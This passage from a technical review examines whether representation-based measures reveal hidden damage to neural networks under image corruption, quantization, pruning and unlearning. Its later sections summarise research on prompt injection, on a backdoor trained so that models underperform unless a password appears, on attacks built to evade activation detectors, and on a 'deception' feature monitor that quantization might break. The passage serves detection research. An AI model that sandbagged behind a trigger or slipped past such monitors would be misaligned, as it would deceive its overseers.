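| Gaussian noise 1 | 88.7% | 0.69 | 0.96 | 58 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 75.2% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 83 |
| Gaussian noise 5 | 68.3% | 0.37 | 0.95 | 128 |
| Motion blur 1 | 93.8% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 34 |
| Motion blur 3 | 85.7% | 0.62 | 0.95 | 76 |
| Motion blur 5 | 81.8% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 94 |
| Fog 1 | 95.2% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 30 |
| Fog 3 | 92.2% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 34 |
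| Fog 5 | 75.8% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 94 |
| JPEG compression 1 | 89.2% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 57 |
| JPEG compression 3 | 85.2% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 77 |
| JPEG compression 5 | 80.0% | 0.56 | 0.96 | 89 |

The strongest Gaussian noise raised the number of components from 33 to 128, beyond the range of 18 to 52 that different sets of clean images produced. Purity never fell below 0.92. Athreya and Rosen infer that corruption splits the classes into small pieces without mixing different classes together.

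The choice of threshold may explain much of this. Athreya and Rosen report the same scores for clean images at the threshold that maximises $0.7P + 0.3H$, so they apparently used this rule, which favours purity, to choose a threshold for each condition separately. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the chosen threshold scores 0.78, not far above the 0.715 that the rule guarantees. A larger threshold might have shown the classes mixing, as the salt-and-pepper diagrams did. Scoring every condition at the same threshold, chosen on clean images, would settle whether the classes break up or mix.

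### What a labelled score adds

Homogeneity followed accuracy closely in this experiment, with a correlation of 0.96 across the thirteen rows of the table. Athreya and Rosen therefore describe the topological signature as an "accuracy-free indicator" of damage. But computing homogeneity and choosing the threshold both require the class of every image. Anyone with those labels can measure accuracy directly by running the same 200 images through the network, which is quicker and needs no access to the activations.

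Homogeneity hardly separates conditions with similar accuracy here. A clearer separation could have made it worth computing even though it needs labels. Gaussian noise at severity 3 and fog at severity 5 give accuracies of 75.2% and 75.8%, with homogeneity at 0.57 and 0.53. Motion blur and JPEG compression, both at severity 3, give accuracies of 85.7% and 85.2%, with homogeneity at 0.62 and 0.64. These differences in homogeneity are small for averages over three probe sets.

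The cluster structure also did not degrade before accuracy did. Fog at severity 3 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while the number of components rose from 33 to 34 and homogeneity fell from 0.87 to 0.83, so in that case accuracy was, if anything, the earlier sign of trouble.

The labelled scores can also show where in the network the classes break up, because an analyst can compute them at every layer. They might identify individual images at risk too, since an image that has drifted away from the rest of its class may be the next to be misclassified, but Athreya and Rosen did not test this. A version without labels would be more useful, because images from a deployed camera rarely have them. For that case, Athreya and Rosen suggest setting the threshold at the largest gap between merge distances, but they did not try this on corrupted images. Such a score would also have to improve on the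 network's confidence, which needs no labels either.

Structure and accuracy degraded together in these experiments. Athreya and Rosen's quantization experiments are better evidence that the two can change separately, because homogeneity fell with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Clusters that change along the way

An analyst can also avoid using labels by comparing each altered image with its original. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately on the activations of training images at several layers of a trained network. They assign a new image to the cluster with the nearest centre at each of these layers, and the sequence of clusters is the image's path. For example, an image with the path 2→1→2→4 is in cluster 2 at the first chosen layer and cluster 4 at the last.

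Path agreement is the share of layers at which an altered image stays in the same cluster as its original, averaged over all $n$ images:

$$\mathrm{PA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\!\left[c_l(x_i') = c_l(x_i)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $c_l(x)$ is the cluster of image $x$ at layer $l$. If an image changes cluster in one layer out of four, its agreement is 75%.

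Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this on a convolutional network that classifies photographs of celebrities as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or less, path agreement was at least 97% and accuracy was at least 99%. At 0.25, path agreement was 90% and accuracy was 93%. From 0.5 upwards, path agreement fell below 40% and accuracy to 73%.

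"Accuracy" here apparently means the share of predictions that match the network's prediction for the clean image. The network classifies only 87% of ordinary test images correctly, but its reported accuracy on unaltered images in a companion experiment is exactly 100%.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler read the result at 0.25 as a sign that clusters change before the network starts to make mistakes. By then, however, 7% of the predictions had already changed. Those images account for some of the 10-point drop in agreement, but for at most 7 points, even if all of them changed cluster in every layer. At least 3 points must therefore come from images whose predictions stayed the same, but this internal change came very late to serve as a warning.

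**Effect of the number of clusters.** The size of the gap between path agreement and accuracy depends partly on the clustering. A prediction changes only when the image crosses a boundary between classes, but path agreement falls when the image crosses a boundary between clusters in any of several layers, and the analyst chooses how many clusters there are. With one cluster per layer, agreement is always 100%. Dividing each layer into more clusters will generally lower it, even with the same network and noise. A k-means boundary can also run through the middle of a continuous cloud of activations, where crossing it may make no difference to the network.

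The gap was wider for small geometric changes. Kroeger and Bindschaedler combined rotations of up to 10°, shifts of up to 5% of the image's width and height, and rescaling of up to 10%, and measured 1,000 images in each condition. In the most striking case, agreement fell to 78% while accuracy was still 92%. (Their text attributes this result to a 10° rotation, but their table lists it under unrotated images with the largest shift and rescaling.) By the same reasoning as before, changed predictions can explain at most 8 of the 22 percentage points of lost agreement, so at least 14 come from images whose predictions stayed the same. This is much better evidence of hidden change than the noise experiment.

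This is weaker evidence that path agreement gives an early warning. All 26 combinations of changes lowered both path agreement and accuracy, and agreement fell 1.7 to 2.8 times as far. An early warning measure would have fallen in some condition while accuracy stayed at 100%, but even the mildest changes lowered accuracy by about two points. Path agreement behaved more like an amplified reading of accuracy, which can be useful when a test set is too small to show a slight drop in accuracy.

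Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest monitoring drift in production to catch brittleness before accuracy drops. Path agreement can't do this directly because it requires the clean original of each image, and a deployed system receives only the altered one. Researchers who have both versions in a laboratory can also compare the gap between the two highest class scores before and after the change. That gap can shrink continuously while the predicted class stays the same, so it would have been the natural baseline for testing the claim that drift gives an earlier warning.

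A related method by Kroeger and Bindschaedler needs neither labels nor original images. They summarised each layer's activations by six statistics, such as the mean and variance, and clustered the summaries. They then flagged any image whose path through the clusters was rare among the training images. They tested the method on three classifiers, using pure noise and pictures from unrelated collections as the unfamiliar images. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 6 to 7% of unfamiliar ones. Flagging images on which the network had low confidence resulted in 21 to 72% of unfamiliar images being accepted.

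This is the study's clearest case of internal structure outperforming confidence, although the test was fairly easy because house numbers look nothing like faces. Kroeger and Bindschaedler did not check whether rare paths predict errors on slightly altered images, such as slightly blurred faces. They also chose the number of clusters using a large collection of random images, and one of the seven unfamiliar sets came from that same collection.

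Clusters may be most useful for explaining why accuracy fell. In another experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to tell cats from dogs, and gave 90% of the training images a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. The network's accuracy was 96.5% when the test images followed the same rule and 54% when the colours were random. Purity, computed over whole paths, fell from 0.96 to 0.54, so the purity score alone added no information beyond accuracy.

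The contents of the clusters were more informative. Of the 4,578 images in one path, 4,576 had a blue patch, and of the 4,572 in another, 4,567 had a red one. An analyst who didn't know about the patches could have discovered the shortcut by looking at these images. Maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction also highlighted the patches, but they have to be read one image at a time, while clustering sorted the whole test set at once.

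### Drift behind an unchanged answer

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, often keep the same answer while their representations move a long way. Their main results come from Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from the SEEDBench benchmark. They ran the test four times with 3,500 images each. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, and the model was right 61.7% of the time on unaltered images.

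The researchers made up to 24 altered versions of each image, most by shifting, padding, cropping, rescaling or rotating it. On up to three of them, they wrote a short phrase naming an answer the model had not chosen. For each version, they measured the cosine distance between the model's final-layer representations of its answer before and after the change, then divided that distance by 0.228, the average for pairs of unrelated images.

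| Change to the image | Answers changed | Drift, relative to unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Rescaling | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Rescaling and padding | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Rotation by 30° | 12.2% | 8.8% |
| Misleading text | 19.2% | 77.7% |

For 37.6% of the images, at least one of the 24 versions changed the answer. Rotation could change the correct answer, for instance when a question asks what is on the left, so the researchers also altered 100 images from another dataset without changing their layout. Blurring changed 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%, so the instability doesn't depend on moving objects.

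Accuracy misses most of this. Among 27,944 shifted images in one run, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points even though 6.2% of the answers changed. The simplest way to detect these changes is to count them, which requires only the model's answers and no access to its activations.

The claim about representations is harder to assess because the drift figures combine images whose answers changed with images whose answers did not. Misleading text changed 19.2% of the answers and produced an average drift of 0.177. If only the images whose answers changed had drifted, they would have moved by 0.92 on average, four times the typical distance between unrelated images. Some of the drift therefore almost certainly comes from images whose answers stayed the same.

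However, the "unchanged" answers may have been worded differently. Wani and colleagues decided whether an answer had changed by comparing the probabilities of the options, but they calculated the 77.7% average drift from answers that the model had worded freely. Different words have different representations, so a reply can drift even when the model still prefers the same option. The standard deviation of the drift was 88.6%, larger than the average, which is consistent with some replies barely moving and others changing a lot.

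Wani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and base their conclusions on other positions, including the last token (a word or part of a word) before the reply begins, where wording can have no effect. With the options listed in the prompt, the cosine similarity between the original and altered representations at that token was 0.918 for misleading text and between 0.976 and 0.995 for the geometric changes. Misleading text still has the largest effect, but these figures are much less dramatic than a move 77.7% of the way to an unrelated image.

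Wani and colleagues report one of their measures separately for the changed answers. It adds up the squared differences between the representations of neighbouring image patches, so it rises when the representation becomes less smooth. Misleading text lowered it by 33.9 on average over all images and by 34.3 when the answer changed. A fifth of the answers changed, so the average for unchanged answers must have been about 33.8. The internal structure therefore changed even when the answer did not, as Wani and colleagues argue. But it changed by about the same amount in both cases, so the measure would not have helped predict which answers would fail. For rotation, the average change was smaller among the changed answers, at 66.8 compared with 72.7 overall.

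### Should added text move a representation?

A robust classifier should represent a slightly shifted image of a cat in much the same way as the original. Writing on the image adds new information. A model that can read will represent the words, and if its representation did not change at all, we would suspect that it had missed them. Drift under added text is therefore not damage in itself. The model fails when it follows instructions in the text instead of answering the user's question, which Wani and colleagues classify as prompt injection.

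The controls support this reading. An empty box of the same size changed 4.3% of the answers, and a box of random characters changed 6.4%, compared with 19.2% for the misleading phrase. Most of the effect comes from the meaning of the words, not from covering part of the picture.

Results from a second family of models suggest that drift is a poor predictor of how many answers change. Misleading text changed 20.3% of the answers in Gemma-3-4B, about as many as in Qwen3-VL-2B. But it moved Gemma's representations by only 18% of the distance between unrelated images, slightly less than rotation did. Random characters moved them by 15% of that distance and changed 12.4% of the answers. Misleading text moved Qwen's representations four times as far as Gemma's, relative to the distance between each model's own unrelated images.

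Larger models did not give more stable answers. From Qwen3-VL-2B to the 4B version, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.4%, but the share of answers changed by misleading text also rose, from 19.2% to 27.0%, before falling to 19.6% in the 8B version. In Gemma-3, that share rose from 20.3% at 4B to 31.6% at 12B. It was below 9% for both LLaVA-OneVision models, although they were also less accurate than these Qwen models. Models that read better may be easier to mislead with text, which would explain part of this pattern, but not why the larger Gemma model also changed more of its answers after shifts and rotations.

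### Prompt injection and topological compression

Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in material that a language model reads for a user, such as a retrieved document. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their data came from TaskTracker, a collection of more than 62,000 prompts. Each prompt combines a user's request with a block of text, and in "poisoned" prompts, the text contains a second, unwanted task. The researchers recorded the last token's representation at several layers because they took it to reflect how the model had processed the whole prompt.

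They also examined backdoor fine-tuning, which trains a model to behave differently when a secret trigger is present. They trained Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B on 3,347 synthetic questions to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, so the evidence on backdoors covers two models rather than six.

Fay and colleagues report that attacks have a common signature, which they call topological compression. It consists of three changes in the persistence barcode:

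- Components merge at larger distances, so the points are more spread out.
- The cloud has fewer loops.
- The remaining loops form later and last longer.

The name refers to the barcode, which becomes simpler as a few large loops replace many small ones. It is a little confusing, since the points themselves move further apart.

These changes are not independent. If every distance in a cloud doubles, its components merge at twice the distance and its loops last twice as long, but the number of loops stays the same. An overall increase in scale could therefore produce the longer merge distances and longer-lived loops without any change of shape. The change in the number of loops is the best evidence that the shape also changes, but it is the least consistent part of the signature. In four of the six models, the number falls in every layer examined. In Phi3-mini it falls in most layers but rises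 in layer 32, and in LLaMA3 70B it shows no clear trend.

To test how distinctive the signature is, Fay and colleagues followed these steps at each layer:

1. Draw 64 random batches of 4,096 clean representations and 64 batches of 4,096 poisoned ones.
2. Compute the barcode of each batch, covering components and loops.
3. Describe each barcode by 41 statistics, such as the mean length of its bars, and discard those that largely duplicate others.
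4. Train a logistic regression on 70% of the batches to tell clean from poisoned, and test it on the rest.

Accuracy was 100% at every layer of every model. The most influential statistic was the mean distance at which components merge. Single-linkage clustering gives the same statistic, and a simple measure of point density might have worked nearly as well.

The signature also persisted in a separate set of attacks designed to evade an activation-based detector. This is encouraging, but the attacks were not designed to evade a topological detector, so they don't test how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it.

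### Why the linear probes matter

Fay and colleagues compared their method with simple linear classifiers trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned representations from Mistral 7B. The best linear classifier at layer 1, linear discriminant analysis, was 99.5% accurate there and 100% accurate at each later layer they examined. The topological method was 100% accurate throughout, so it had almost no room to improve on the linear one.

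The two methods also performed different tasks. A linear probe classifies a single prompt, while the topological method classifies a batch of 4,096 prompts that are all clean or all poisoned. The second task is far easier. Suppose some quantity is normally distributed in both groups but averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher in poisoned prompts. A threshold halfway between the two averages would classify only 52% of single prompts correctly. A batch average has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the same threshold would classify more than 99.9% of batches correctly.

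The test batches must also share many prompts with the training batches. For each kind of prompt, 64 batches of 4,096 amount to 262,144 draws, over four times the size of the whole collection. The perfect score shows that clean and poisoned prompts have different distributions, but it doesn't show that the barcode could flag an attack on one user.

The success of the linear probes raises further doubt about what the topology reflects. A poisoned prompt contains an extra task, so its content differs from that of a clean prompt, whatever the model does with it. Linear discriminant analysis can separate the two after a single layer, which suggests that much of the difference is present before the model has done much processing. To isolate the effect of an attack, researchers could compare poisoned prompts with clean ones that contain an equally long and unrelated passage but no instruction.

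Fay and colleagues accept that linear probes separate the inputs well. They present topology as a way to describe how the two groups differ, which a probe's accuracy doesn't show. This defence is reasonable, and it makes the barcode classifier's accuracy largely irrelevant. The method's value then depends on whether the description helps us understand the model's behaviour.

Fay and colleagues also analyzed single prompts by plotting each unit's activation in one layer against the activation of the same-numbered unit in the next, then computing the barcode of the resulting two-dimensional point cloud. In Mistral 7B, the loops were more complex for clean prompts in the early layers and for poisoned prompts from about layer 12. Shuffling the units removed this difference, so it depends on how particular units change from layer to layer. Clean and poisoned prompts also tended to differ most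 in the layers where loop complexity varied most across all prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.78. An analyst without labels could therefore use that variation to decide which layers to inspect.

The other analysis divided the attacks by outcome. For each prompt, Fay and colleagues took the nearest neighbours of its representation and compared the variance along their main direction with the variance in all other directions. In the middle layers, the neighbours spread over more directions than for clean prompts whether the model carried out the hidden instruction or ignored it, and over fewer when the model refused. A detector based on this wider spread would therefore group attacks that the model ignored with attacks that succeeded.

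## Experiments that compress or edit the model

Compression reverses the design of the input experiments: the images or texts stay the same and the weights change. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced levels. In a common scheme with $b$ bits, a group of weights shares one step size $s$, set by the largest weight in the group:

$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

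If the largest weight is 0.635, 8-bit quantization rounds weights to multiples of 0.005, so a weight of 0.0132 becomes 0.015. At 4 bits the step is about 0.09, and the same weight becomes zero. Pruning sets some weights, usually the smallest, to exactly zero and leaves the rest at full precision.

Engineers compress networks to save memory and computation, and they usually accept the result if accuracy barely falls, so compression is a realistic case in which structure might degrade while accuracy stays stable. Rounding errors are unlikely to produce the harmless rescalings described earlier, which require an exactly matching change in the next layer. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights, unlike robustness to noise in the inputs, constrains the hidden geometry.

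### A vision transformer at 8 bits

Athreya and Rosen quantized the linear layers of their CIFAR-10 vision transformer to 8 bits. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.0%, and its classes broke up slightly in the later layers:

| Layer | Homogeneity, full precision | Homogeneity, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 11 (last) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Purity in the last layer was 0.98 both times. Athreya and Rosen conclude that accuracy is an insufficient proxy for the quality of compression.

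Accuracy fell by only two points, but this raised the error rate by half, from 4% to 6%. The loss of homogeneity is roughly what we would expect from that loss of accuracy. In the same researchers' experiment with corrupted images, mild motion blur also lowered accuracy by two points, and it lowered homogeneity by 0.03, compared with 0.05 here.

Scores for the same unquantized network also vary between measurements, by about half as much as the reported effect. Each homogeneity score is an average over three probe sets of 200 images. Elsewhere in the paper, the unquantized network scores 0.87 in the last layer and 0.77 in the one before it, instead of 0.85 and 0.71. Those differences are 0.02 and 0.06, while the drops that Athreya and Rosen attribute to quantization are 0.05 and 0.10. Homogeneity fell in every layer from 7 to 11, so the effect is probably real, although layers of one network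 are not independent measurements.

They also report that a ResNet-50 kept exactly the same accuracy, 89.5%, after quantization, while its cluster diagrams became less orderly. This would be a clearer case of damage that accuracy doesn't reveal, but they give no purity or homogeneity scores for it. The method they describe also quantizes only linear layers, and a standard ResNet-50 has just one, the readout. They recorded the representations before the readout, so quantizing it can't have changed them. The difference between the diagrams must have another cause, such as a different quantizer from the one described or different plotting settings.

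Athreya and Rosen did not test whether the quantized transformer was more fragile than the original, though they could have run both versions on the corrupted images from their other experiment. If the quantized version lost more accuracy under noise, the fall in homogeneity might have been an early sign of that fragility.

### Compressed models that disagree

Researchers had run that kind of test years earlier without measuring representations at all. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks for each compression setting and took the most common prediction for each image. They then listed the images on which the compressed networks' most common prediction differed from that of the uncompressed ones. For ResNet-50s on the 50,000 ImageNet test images, the results were:

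| Compression | Accuracy | Images with a different prediction | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |

With 8-bit weights, accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points, but the prediction changed on about 4% of the images. Hooker and colleagues concluded that stable accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions, and this became a standard warning about compression.

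The table also suggests that much of the disagreement at mild settings has little to do with compression. Storing weights in 16 bits hardly alters them, yet it changed almost as many predictions as 8-bit quantization did, and more than pruning 30% of the weights did. If the compressed and uncompressed groups came from separate training runs, they may differ on around 2,000 images by chance alone. A second group of uncompressed networks would have tested this. Chance could also account for many of the classes counted as affected by 16-bit storage. There were 58 of these, and about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance at the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used. The effects of heavy pruning far exceed both of these levels.

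Many of the affected images have no clear correct label. Uncompressed networks classified only 39.8% of the affected images correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 59% of these images contained several objects that could each justify a label, compared with 40% of the other images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a changed prediction isn't necessarily a mistake.

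The tests on corrupted images give better evidence of harm. In relative terms, networks with 90% of their weights pruned were 5% less accurate than unpruned networks on clean images, 8% less accurate on brightened images, and 40% less accurate on images with shot noise, which imitates the graininess of low light. Compression can therefore cause fragility that accuracy on clean images understates, and an ordinary robustness benchmark detects it.

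### Nearest neighbours change more often than classes

Retrieval systems give the clearest sign that compression rearranges representations. A retrieval system turns a query and every candidate document or image into vectors and returns the candidate most similar to the query. That candidate is the query's nearest neighbour in representation space, so counting the answers that change after compression also measures how well compression preserves neighbourhoods.

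Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, rounded the weights of several models to 4 bits and counted how often the top result changed. They used each fine-tuned vision transformer both to classify images and to search for similar ones. For one text model, they read the same vectors with both a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour search.

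| Model | Changed classes | Changed nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text) | 8.6% | 41.2% |

The difference comes from how far the best candidate's score is above the second best. If rounding changes every score by at most $\varepsilon$, the best candidate is certain to stay first only if its lead is at least $2\varepsilon$, as with the guarantee for persistence diagrams. Training a classifier pushes the right class's score above all the others, which creates a large lead. Training a retrieval model compares each right answer with a sample of wrong ones, and does not push the scores of the best and second-best documents apart. The median lead was 5.73 times $2\varepsilon$ in classification but only 0.081 times $2\varepsilon$ in search, so most of the changes in neighbours came from near-ties.

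These changes do little harm to classification, because swapping two almost equally close neighbours rarely moves an image across a decision boundary. They can matter a lot for search, though. Zhou and colleagues checked the text results against human relevance labels and found that when a relevant first result changed, its replacement was irrelevant 66% of the time.

Average scores hide most of the changes in individual outputs. For the image-search model CLIP ViT-L/14, the share of captions for which the right image ranked first fell by only 1.3%, but 24.6% of the first results changed. One in nine right answers became wrong, and almost as many wrong answers became right, so the average changed little. In a system that answers questions from retrieved passages, quantizing the query encoder changed 24 to 32% of answers but moved the share of exactly correct answers by at most 1.6 percentage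 points.

The group tried five rounding methods besides simple rounding. Better methods reduced the problem, but retrieval remained much less stable than classification with all five.

### Features inside a quantized language model

The usual headline score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next token of a text. For $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

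A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) compared this score with a measure of internal change based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular topic. Duan used an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

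Duan ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original and quantized models, using the same dictionary for both, and correlated each feature's activations between the two models. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" if it was below 0.5. The percentages cover the 7,144 features that were active on more than one token in a thousand.

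| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | -5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Quantizing the model to 7 bits improved perplexity but degraded 18.7% of the active features. Duan infers that good perplexity is not enough evidence that findings about the original model's features still hold after quantization.

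The improvement in perplexity is doubtful. Duan's unquantized Gemma has a perplexity of 458.5, or 46.4 with more context. Another 2026 study, by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, reports 8.73 for the same model and collection of texts, possibly because they began every passage with the start-of-text marker that Gemma models are designed to receive. Duan does not mention using one. The model was therefore predicting text unusually badly even before quantization. Rounding might have partly offset that problem, so the result is weak evidence that 7-bit weights would improve perplexity in normal use. The features may also behave differently when the model is working properly.

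The share of degraded features also depends on the cut-off and the layer measured. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model that Duan also tested, 62% of features survived at 6 bits with a cut-off of 0.9, compared with 80% at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. The layer mattered even more, with 99.95% of features surviving in layer 2 of the same quantized model.

Features that were never strongly active were the most likely to degrade. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activation, 5% survived quantization to 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Pruning degraded largely the same features as quantization. A fixed amount of noise would produce this pattern, since it disturbs a weak signal more than a strong one. If the weak features contribute little to the output, the model can lose precision in many of them without giving worse answers.

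Duan did not test whether the degraded features affected any task, but names this as the next step. The finding matters most for tools that use the features directly, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when a "deception" feature exceeds a threshold. That monitor could stop working even if the model's answers all stayed the same. At 8 bits, though, almost all the features survived by Duan's standard.

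### Knowledge that perplexity understates

Perplexity can miss the loss of an ability that a better test of behaviour can detect. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, studied models whose activations, rather than weights, are rounded to 4 bits as they run. They asked the models trivia questions without any text to consult. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best-tuned quantizer raised perplexity from 7.81 to 8.36 and lowered accuracy on one set of questions from 56.2% to 50.3%.

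A 7% rise in perplexity and a 10% relative fall in accuracy are not on a common scale, so they don't prove by themselves that perplexity understates the damage. A control experiment by Sathyanarayanan and Xu provides better evidence. They replaced the rounding errors of a less well-tuned quantizer with random noise of the same overall power, and perplexity hardly changed, at 8.94 compared with 8.84. But with the noise, the model gave wrong answers to 506 of the 777 questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 227 with the real rounding errors.

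The lost answers were mostly obscure facts. At the best 4-bit setting, each of the four models lost 43 to 51% of the correct answers that none of the other three gave. Of the correct answers that all four gave, three models lost 6 to 9% and the fourth lost 19%. Perplexity on ordinary text gives such facts little weight, but it still ranked 33 of 34 pairs of settings in the same order as the trivia questions did.

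**The effect of rotation.** The same experiments show a limit of many geometric measures. When a quantizer rounds an activation vector, the largest number in the vector sets the step size, and numbers smaller than half a step become zero. In one group of inputs in Qwen3-1.7B, the largest number is about 28 times the typical size. A 4-bit step is then about four times the typical size, so numbers below about twice the typical size become zero. Rotating the vector first spreads the large number over many coordinates. The largest number is then only 3.7 times the typical size, and only numbers below about a quarter of the typical size become zero.

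Rotation does not change CKA or the Euclidean silhouette, but it has a large effect on robustness. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B had a perplexity of 142 without rotation and about 9 with it. A measure that is unchanged by rotation therefore cannot predict how well a model will tolerate this kind of quantization.

The crest factor, which is the ratio of the largest number to the typical one, was more useful. In Qwen3-4B, it located a fault that the trivia test had detected. A shortcut in the rotation had left one type of input with a crest factor of 7.0, compared with 3.5 to 3.9 for fully rotated inputs. Rotating that input fully cut the loss on trivia questions from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The crest factor was less reliable as a general predictor, and did not identify which unrotated models would do worst on the benchmarks.

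### When other components compensate

A network's output can also change little when one part is damaged because the other parts compensate. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this compensation with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", which a model should complete with "Mary". They identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) that raise the score of the correct name.

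In Pythia-410M, they rounded ten of these heads to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead fell by 1.70, but the lead itself fell by only 0.54. Part of the compensation came from other heads that normally lower the right name's score, which lowered it less because they had a weaker signal to respond to.

Larger models compensated less. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads contributing 0.5 to the lead, the lead didn't shrink in the smallest model (410 million parameters) but fell by 0.38 in the largest (12 billion). Compression that is harmless in a small model may therefore harm a larger one. The result covers one narrow task, but it demonstrates a mechanism by which internal damage can be nearly invisible in the output. It doesn't show whether a model that is already compensating fails sooner under a second disturbance, such as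 an unusual prompt.

### Counting changed answers instead

For most decisions about compression, counting changed predictions is the better first test. As with altered images, it needs only outputs, in this case from the original and compressed models on the same inputs. Because the two models share their training, the count also avoids the chance disagreement that probably inflated the 2019 figures. Athreya and Rosen could have done this count on their 200 images in seconds.

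The margin between a model's top two candidates shows which answers are close to changing, which a count of changed answers cannot show. Zhou and colleagues used this margin to decide which images a 4-bit classifier should pass to the full-precision version. Passing on the quarter with the smallest margins recovered 85 to 93% of the accuracy lost to quantization. They also used unlabelled data to set a margin above which a compressed model's answer could be trusted to match the original's. With a 10% limit on undetected changes, the check accepted 85% of classifications and 11% of text searches.

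These checks cover only the task and inputs tested. A classifier can pass them and still work poorly for image search, as the changes in nearest neighbours show. Developers therefore have a reason to measure a network's representations directly if they plan to reuse them for new tasks, want to monitor the network's features, or need to find which layer caused a compressed model to lose an ability.

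### Unlearning: changed answers over similar representations

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain material, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. The edit is meant to change the model's answers, but it may leave the underlying knowledge in place.

Lowering a simple classifier's final-layer bias for the class "truck" by 1,000 stops it from ever predicting "truck". Accuracy on trucks falls to zero, but the hidden representations stay the same, so the silhouette score does not change and CKA between the original and edited networks is 1. Restoring the original bias fully recovers the ability.

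*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared language models before and after unlearning, using CKA among other measures of their representations. Many models that seemed to have forgotten the material regained their original behaviour after a little further training. Their representations had stayed largely intact, whereas forgetting that was hard to reverse came with deeper changes.

Structural measures have a clearer purpose in model editing than in compression, because wrong answers alone don't show whether knowledge was suppressed or erased. But CKA is a risky choice because it is insensitive to deleted components and sensitive to a few distant points. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge survives, nor a low value that it was erased.

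Retraining is a more direct test. An evaluator can briefly train the edited model on related material and see whether the forgotten answers return. The training examples should not contain those answers, or the model may learn them afresh. It also helps to compare the edited model with one that never saw the forgotten material but gets the same training. If the edited model recovers the answers much faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

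## Experiments that change the training

Researchers can also change how networks are trained, instead of compressing or editing them afterward, and compare the resulting networks. Some train networks to resist attacks and then look for changes in the representations. Others add a term to the training loss that rewards a particular structure in the representations, then test whether the networks are more robust.

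Adversarial training is the usual way to train for robustness. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss on the most harmful altered version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

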